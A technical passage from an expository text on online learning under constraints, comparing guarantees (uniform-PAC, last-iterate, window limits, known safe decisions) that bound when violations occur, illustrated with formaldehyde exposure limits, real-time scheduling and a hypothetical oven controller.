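Engineers prove before deployment that a set of tasks will respect its window limits, and they can design the scheduler to make this easier. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) describes a scheduler that sets each job's priority according to whether the task's earlier jobs met their deadlines. After a job finishes on time, the task's next job gets a lower priority, which frees the processor for tasks that can tolerate fewer misses. This requires a record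 of recent jobs. A running total of misses since the start, such as the one in a √T bound, would not be enough, because it counts a miss in the previous round the same as one a year ago.

### Short-term exposure at work

Factories that use formaldehyde, an irritating gas, have to limit how much of it their workers breathe. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sets a limit of 0.75 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours.

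On its own, this average would allow very high concentrations for short periods. A worker who breathed clean air for the rest of the day could spend 15 minutes at 24 ppm, or one minute at 360 ppm. OSHA therefore also limits the 15-minute average to 2 ppm, according to an archived OSHA page that lists both limits.

The two limits rule out different patterns of exposure. Steady exposure to 1 ppm all day meets the 15-minute limit but exceeds the eight-hour one. Half an hour at 4 ppm uses only a third of the day's allowance but exceeds the 15-minute limit throughout. With both limits in force, a worker can spend at most three hours a day at 2 ppm, and only if the air is clean for the other five.

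Shorter peaks are still possible within the 15 minutes. One minute at 30 ppm followed by 14 minutes of clean air averages 2 ppm. An absolute ceiling would rule this out, and the US standard used to have one. Until 1987, according to OSHA, it combined an eight-hour average of 3 ppm with a ceiling of 5 ppm and a maximum peak of 10 ppm. That year's revision lowered the average to 1 ppm, replaced the ceiling with the 15-minute limit and removed the peak limit. The new limits were much stricter for almost any realistic exposure, but in principle they allowed a higher concentration for a single minute.

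An average over any window can still hide a peak within that window, so the window's length should depend on how quickly harm becomes irreversible. Fifteen minutes may be short enough for a gas that irritates the lungs over several minutes, but even one second could be too long for the balancing robot.

### Combining the limits

Most of these fields limit the long-run average and also set a separate limit for short periods or particularly dangerous conditions. Some add an absolute limit.

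| Field | Long-run average | Short periods or dangerous conditions | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection systems | failure probability per demand | controlled through the test interval | none in the target |
| Aviation | about 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per flight hour | limits on hidden failures and on the risk once one is present | no single failure may cause a catastrophe |
| Nuclear maintenance | yearly core damage frequency | risk accumulated during maintenance | ceiling on the momentary frequency |
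| Real-time control | at most about m/k of deadlines missed | at most m misses in any k deadlines | no misses at all, for hard deadlines |
| Formaldehyde | 0.75 ppm over eight hours | 2 ppm over 15 minutes | 10 ppm peak, until 1987 |

Unlike the other limits, the aviation rule against single failures does not depend on a probability. However reliable a component is, the manufacturer has to assume that it will fail and show that the aircraft survives.

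The oven's owner could adopt the same combination. Under the √T bound alone, the oven could use up its allowance for a million minutes, 10,000 degrees, in 200 minutes. Suppose the cut-out limits the temperature to 100 °C, so that no minute adds more than 20 degrees. Suppose also that a second rule limits the total excess in any 60 consecutive minutes to 100 degrees. The oven would then take about 100 hours to use up the 10,000 degrees. An operator who reads the log at the end of every eight-hour shift would discover the problem after an excess of at most 800 degrees.

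The √T bound would still be useful. The hourly rule alone allows 100 degrees in every hour, or about 1.7 million degrees over the million minutes, 167 times what the bound allows.

A simple device could enforce the hourly rule. Before each minute, it adds up the excess from the previous 59 minutes and keeps the heater off if the sum is above 80 degrees, since the next minute could add another 20. This works as long as the background temperature stays below 80 °C, because an oven with its heater off then meets the limit.

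The √T bound on violations would still hold with the device installed. Turning off the heater can only lower the temperature, so the actual violation is never larger than the one the controller's own choice would have caused. The controller still receives each constraint function, so it can keep learning as if the oven had followed its choice. But the regret bound would no longer cover the oven's actual output, because it does not count the production lost while the device keeps the heater off.

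## Which guarantees limit when violations occur?

The device that enforces the oven's hourly rule works because switching off the heater is always safe. A learner in the standard model does not know in advance of any decision that is always safe, so no algorithm can rule out a large violation in a round that the adversary chooses.

### A violation that no learner can avoid

Suppose the learner picks a number x_t between 0 and 1, and the adversary sees it before revealing the constraint. If x_t is at least 1/2, the adversary reveals g(x) = x, which only x = 0 satisfies. If x_t is below 1/2, it reveals g(x) = 1 − x, which only x = 1 satisfies. Either way, the violation is at least 1/2, out of a maximum of 1.

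The standard assumptions all hold. Both functions are convex with a slope of size 1, and one decision still satisfies the constraint. The adversary can also choose when the violation occurs, for example by revealing g(x) = −1, which every decision satisfies, for a million rounds and then forcing a violation in the next one.

Choosing x_t at random does not help the learner, because an adversary that cannot see x_t can pick between the two functions with a fair coin. The expected violation is then (x_t + 1 − x_t)/2 = 1/2 for every x_t.

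A learner could limit the forced violation to 1/2 by always choosing 1/2, but a learner with low regret cannot do that. Suppose the loss is 1 − x in every round, the constraint has been harmless so far, and regret is at most √t at every round t. Over a million rounds, the total loss is at most 1,000, so x_t is at least 0.999 in at least one round. An adversary that waits for such a round forces a violation of at least 0.999.

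After the trap, only one decision remains, and the learner can comply from then on by choosing it. With d dials, the adversary can repeat the trap once per dial, in consecutive rounds or widely separated ones, for a total violation of at least d/2. The set of allowed decisions has diameter √d, so the total is at least √d/2 in units of GD, the same order as the lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite for algorithms with √T regret.

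The trap does not work on the oven as long as the background stays below 80 °C, because less power is always safer, but it works on a vehicle that must choose a lane before it can see which one is blocked.

Any useful limit on violations in individual rounds therefore needs further assumptions. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) contrasts bounding the sum of violations, as research on long-term constraints does, with requiring the learner to satisfy the constraint at every step. Several guarantees lie between the two.

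### Limiting the number of errors of each size

Dann and colleagues call an algorithm uniform-PAC (for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N(ε) ≤ F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for every ε > 0 at once.

Here an error is the shortfall in expected reward in one episode, N(ε) is the number of errors larger than ε over an unlimited run, and F is a polynomial. If F is 1/ε², the learner makes at most 100 errors above 0.1 and 10,000 above 0.01, however long it runs.

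An ordinary PAC guarantee covers only one value of ε, fixed in advance. Many algorithms with such a guarantee stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best, so they can keep making errors of ε/2 forever. If an algorithm makes 1/ε² large errors and then errs by up to ε in every episode, its regret is about 1/ε² + εT. Even with the best choice of ε, this is of order T^(2/3).

Uniform-PAC gives a √T bound instead. With F = 1/ε², at most 1/ε² errors can be larger than ε, for every ε. The k-th largest error is therefore at most 1/√k, because if it were larger, at least k errors would exceed some ε for which 1/ε² is less than k. The T largest errors then add up to at most 2√T.

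This argument works for any order of the errors, so the guarantee doesn't restrict when they happen. After a million error-free episodes, the learner can still make an error of almost 1, followed by one of 0.7 and one of 0.58. But the guarantee limits the total error in a late burst. Over the next 1,000 episodes, the errors add up to at most about 62, whereas an anytime √t bound would allow 1,000.

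Dann and colleagues achieve uniform-PAC with an optimistic algorithm called UBEV. It follows the policy with the highest plausible reward and judges what is plausible from confidence intervals. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, an interval after n observations has a half-width of about

√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n).

As with lil'UCB's bonus, the width of an action's interval depends only on the number of observations of that action, so the interval does not widen while the action goes unchosen. The ln ln n term makes the intervals valid at all times at once, and it grows very slowly. At a million observations it is 2.6, while ln n is 13.8.

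The resulting limit is finite but can be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of errors above ε is at most SAH⁴/ε² times the smaller of 1 + εS²A and S. With 10 states (S), 3 actions (A) and 10 steps (H), an error can be as large as 10, and the formula gives a limit of three million errors above 1.

These theorems concern rewards, but the same counting works for constraint violations. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for constrained Markov decision processes. With high probability, at most on the order of 1/ε⁷ episodes have a violation above ε, and the same limit applies to reward errors.

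Their algorithm is a multiplier method with regularization that prevents the oscillation typical of such methods. The regularization and the step size both shrink over time, so the policy converges to the true optimum without a fixed horizon. The algorithm uses an exploration bonus like UBEV's instead of the usual one. In a small simulated task, it converged while the baselines failed to converge or kept oscillating. The theorem assumes that the environment does not change and that some policy, which the learner need not know, satisfies the constraints with some margin.

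The exponent of 7 makes this a weak limit in practice. The k-th largest violation can be of order k^(−1/7), which is 0.14 for k equal to a million, so a million episodes could each have a violation of that size. The omitted constant also includes H^25, which is about 34 million even for episodes of two steps.

For constraints that change arbitrarily, the projection method with two dials also limits the total number of violations, to 6.66/ε^(3/2). This limit holds with certainty rather than high probability, but it still doesn't restrict when violations occur, and the forced violation shows that it can't.

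### Limiting the error in every round

To control timing, Liu and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) in every round t,

where Δ_t is the error in round t and F is a power of 1/t multiplied by logarithmic factors. This is their uniform last-iterate guarantee. If F is 1/√t, errors above 0.1 can occur only in the first 100 rounds and errors above 0.01 only in the first 10,000. A uniform-PAC guarantee with F = 1/ε² allows the same numbers of errors but sets no deadline for them. After a million rounds, clean or not, every later error must be below 0.001.

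Elimination achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Suppose a controller starts with K heating programs, runs the remaining ones in turn, and never brings back one it has dropped. By round t, each remaining program has at least t/K readings, so its confidence interval has a width of order √(K log(Kt/δ)/t), and it can be worse than the best program by only a few such widths. With two programs and δ = 0.01, this limit after a million rounds is 0.0062, ignoring constant factors. Comparing the programs only at the ends of phases of growing length replaces log t with log log t and lowers the limit to 0.0040.

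No algorithm can improve on the exponent of 1/2 in the worst case. If errors always fell like t^(−κ) with κ above 1/2, regret would grow like T^(1−κ), more slowly than √T. But every bandit algorithm has regret of order √T on some problem.

Liu and colleagues also extend elimination to tasks with several steps per episode, but their algorithm has to compare every deterministic policy. With 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 3^100 policies, or about 5×10^47. Even ignoring constants, the error bound for this task falls below the largest possible error only after about 3 billion episodes.

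Elimination can also limit violations when the constraint is fixed and the learner sees only noisy readings. The oven's controller could run its K programs in turn and drop any program whose confidence interval lies entirely above the temperature limit. If at least one program is safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the violation in every round t is at most of order √(K log(Kt/δ)/t).

The guarantee depends on the environment staying the same, and dropping programs for good makes a change especially harmful. Suppose the controller has settled on its most productive program after a million minutes without a violation, and then the extractor fan fails. That program now overheats the oven every minute. A cooler program would still be safe, but the controller has dropped it and never tries it again. An optimistic algorithm that keeps retesting its options would eventually find the cooler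 program.

### A limit on each violation of a known constraint

Yuan and Lamperski bound the violation in every round by order T^(−1/6). For a horizon of a million rounds, this bound is 0.1, ignoring constants. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a horizon of a trillion rounds.

The exponent −1/6 comes from the size of violation at which the penalty outweighs the loss. In each round, the loss can raise the violation g by at most order 1/√T, and the penalty lowers it by an amount proportional to g·s², where s is the slope of the constraint function. The proof assumes that the center of the surrounding ball, of radius R, satisfies the constraint, so convexity implies that s is at least g/R. The penalty therefore lowers the violation by an amount at least proportional to g³, and it outweighs the loss once g³ reaches order 1/√T, which is when g reaches order T^(−1/6).

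The slope is often much steeper than this worst case. For the oven, it is 50 at every power. If the slope stays above a fixed value near the limit, the penalty's effect is proportional to g, and the balance point is of order 1/√T, as on the edges of the diamond. For a million rounds, this is 0.001 instead of 0.1.

The constraint must be fixed, known and differentiable, with a slope that changes gradually, and the first decision may violate it by at most order T^(−1/6). For m constraints g_1 to g_m, Yuan and Lamperski apply the method to the single function log(exp g_1 + … + exp g_m). This function is never below the largest of the g_i, so its bound also holds for each g_i.

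But the combined function is too strict by up to ln m. If a decision meets two constraints with a margin of 0.5 each, the function equals ln 2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19, which is positive, so the decision counts as a violation. If no decision has large enough margins, the combined constraint cannot be satisfied.

Going many rounds without a violation doesn't tighten this bound. With a horizon of two million rounds, the limit on each violation is 0.089. After a million rounds without violations, the √T bound on squared violations still allows about 178,000 violations of that size in a row. Unlike a bound on the total alone, the method rules out a late violation of full size. However, a designer who knows the constraint and has enough computing power could avoid violations by projecting each decision onto the permitted set.

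### Limiting the violation in every window

A window limit applies to every run of consecutive rounds:

v_s + … + v_t ≤ σ + ρ(t − s + 1) for all s ≤ t.

Rene Cruz used this form in 1991 to describe bursts of traffic in communication networks. The number σ limits the size of a burst, and ρ limits the long-run rate. The form resembles the limits on missed deadlines in control systems, but it limits the total size of violations instead of their number.

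A single running number is enough to check the limit. Start with B_0 = 0 and update

B_t = max(0, B_{t−1} + v_t − ρ).

The window limit holds if and only if B_t never exceeds σ. B_t cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, further time without violations does not increase the violations allowed later.

With V = 1, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.001, a learner can violate by at most 1,010 in total over a million rounds, about the same as under a √T bound with C = 1. But after a million rounds without a violation, it can commit only 10 full violations in a row, compared with 1,000 under the anytime bound, and after that about one per 1,000 rounds.

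Aggarwal builds the same resetting balance into a learning algorithm, LEDGER. At each step, the algorithm adds the noisy constraint reading to the balance, subtracts a small amount, and resets the balance to zero if it is negative. The weight on the constraint grows exponentially with the balance, so the algorithm becomes more conservative as recent excess accumulates.

LEDGER's limit on the net excess is of order √(T log T) for short and long windows alike. With exact readings and GD = 1, the explicit bound for a million rounds is about 108,000 on average over runs. The limit therefore restricts short bursts no better than a bound on the total violation does, even though a clean record adds no credit to the balance.

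A useful window limit has to shrink with the window, as strongly adaptive regret does. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook by Francesco Orabona, defines it as the largest regret over all windows of a given length n. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if this regret is within logarithmic factors in T of the best possible rate for n rounds, typically √n. Adaptive regret, an older notion, is the largest regret over windows of every length. In the worst case it is at least of order √T, so a bound on it is uninformative for windows of up to about √T rounds.

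A learner with strongly adaptive regret can limit violations in every window by using the clipped constraint, max(0, g_t), as its loss. If some decision satisfies the constraint throughout a window, its loss there is zero, so the learner's total violation equals its regret against that decision. For a window of n rounds, this is at most C√n, where C includes the logarithmic factors. An unbroken run of full violations, each of size V, can therefore last at most (C/V)² rounds, no matter how many rounds without violations came before it. With C = 10 and V = 1, the limit is 100 rounds.

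The safe decision has to be safe only within that window, so the learner recovers after the extractor fan fails. The drawback is that this learner ignores how well its decisions perform apart from safety, and even an oven that never heats would satisfy the guarantee.

*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) bounds both regret and violation over windows. A central forecaster predicts an unknown outcome, such as the background temperature, for many decision makers with different goals and constraints. Each decision maker then takes the best action among those that would meet its constraints if the forecast were correct. The decision makers don't need to remember past violations.

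Regret and the soft sum of each constraint both grow sublinearly on every subsequence of rounds that the designer specifies, and these subsequences can include all windows. A million rounds contain about 5×10^11 windows, but the bounds depend on that number only through its logarithm, which is about 27. An earlier algorithm's bounds grew in proportion to the number itself, so they were useless for covering all windows.

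A subsequence can also depend on information that the forecaster sees before each round. The oven's designer could specify all minutes with a solvent-coated load, and violations would then have to become rare among those minutes, not only on average over all loads. However, cool minutes can still cancel hot ones within a subsequence, and a sublinear bound does little to limit violations within a few rounds. The method also assumes that the constraint is linear in the outcome and that the adversary fixes the outcome probabilities before seeing the forecast.

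With two dials, the projection method gives a window limit on cumulative violation without cancellation, because its limit of 6.66 on the sum of 3/2 powers also holds over any part of the run. By Hölder's inequality, the violation in any n consecutive rounds is at most 3.54 · n^(1/3), in units of GD. For 1,000 rounds this is about 35, whether they come first or after a million rounds without violation. In Cruz's form, the method satisfies a window limit with σ = 81 and ρ = 0.001.

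Learners can satisfy some window constraints exactly. If a rule depends only on the learner's own decisions, such as a cap on average heater power over any ten minutes, the learner can check each decision before making it. The hard part is switching decisions without breaking the rule partway. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) studies how a learner repeating one permitted decision can switch to another. For windows of w rounds, the switch takes at most w − 1 rounds if every window of old decisions followed by new ones is permitted. A cap on the largest value in the window meets this condition. A rule against large jumps between successive rounds would not, so the learner would have to move in smaller steps.

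### Slow change and known safe decisions

A learner can satisfy the constraint in every round if the constraint changes slowly and the learner sees it exactly. Suppose that, for every decision x, g_t(x) rises by at most δ from one round to the next. If the learner's first decision satisfies the constraint and every later decision x has g_{t−1}(x) ≤ −δ, the learner never violates the constraint, because g_t(x) ≤ g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0.

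If the oven's background rises by at most half a degree per minute, the controller can use the last minute's background to aim for 79.5 °C. It gives up 0.01 of full power every minute, and the oven never exceeds 80 °C. When the fan fails, the background jumps by 50 degrees, which breaks the assumption, so the 80 °C limit is no longer guaranteed.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) combines zero violation with a regret bound of order √(V_g T) + √(V_f T), where V_g and V_f are the total changes in the constraints and in the losses. If the constraints change by a millionth per round over a million rounds, V_g is 1 and the first term is 1,000. If they change by a thousandth per round, the first term is about 31,600. The method requires decisions that meet the constraints with some margin.

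A known safe decision with a margin also lets a learner comply while it learns an unknown constraint from noisy readings. Suppose the oven's operator knows that the background never exceeds 60 °C and that full power adds at most 200 degrees. Zero power leaves a margin of 20 degrees, so any power up to 0.1 is certainly safe. The controller starts at 0.1 and measures the result. Once the readings show that full power very probably adds no more than 60 degrees, it can go up to 0.33. When further readings lower that bound to 51 degrees, it can go up to 0.39, close to the true limit of 0.4. At each stage, the controller uses only powers that are safe for every value still consistent with the data, so the oven complies in every round with high probability.

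Avoiding violations reduces output during the cautious period. Kitamura and colleagues list regret bounds for several constrained Markov decision process algorithms, including DOPE, which starts from a known safe policy and has zero violation. Its bound is H/b times that of OptCMDP, whose violations can add up to order √K over K episodes. Here H is the number of steps per episode, and b is the margin by which some policy meets the constraint. With 10 steps per episode, DOPE's bound is 10 times as large as OptCMDP's if the margin is 1, and 100 times as large if it is 0.1.

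A safe decision exactly at the limit is not enough. Aggarwal considers a learner that picks x between 0 and 1 under one of two constraint functions, c(x − 1) or c·x. x = 0 is safe under both, but has no margin under c·x. The learner wants x to be large, which is safe only under c(x − 1). If c is small enough, the learner cannot reliably tell the two functions apart from T noisy readings. In the worst case, a learner with √T regret must therefore incur a total excess of order √(T log T).

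The table compares the guarantees with V = 1, every unspecified constant set to 1 and no logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Main assumptions | Still possible after a million clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime √t bound (Sarkar and Sinha) | total violation so far | one decision is safe in every round | 1,000 full violations in a row |
| Uniform-PAC, 1/ε² | number of reward errors of each size | unchanging environment | one full-size error, or 100 errors of 0.1 in a row |
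| Uniform-PAC for violations, 1/ε⁷ | number of violations of each size | unchanging environment, some policy has a margin | one full violation, or 10 million of 0.1 in a row |
| Uniform last-iterate, 1/√t | reward error in each round | unchanging environment | errors below 0.001 |
| Single-step bound, T^(−1/6) | each violation | known, fixed, differentiable constraint | 178,000 violations of 0.089, for a horizon of two million |
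| Window limit, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.001 | total violation in every window | an algorithm or device that enforces it | 10 full violations in a row |
| Projection method, two dials | number of violations of each size | one decision is safe in every round | one full violation, or 210 of 0.1 |
| Margin against slow change | each violation | exact readings, small change per round | none |
| Known safe decision | each violation | fixed constraint, known margin | none, except in runs with total probability δ |
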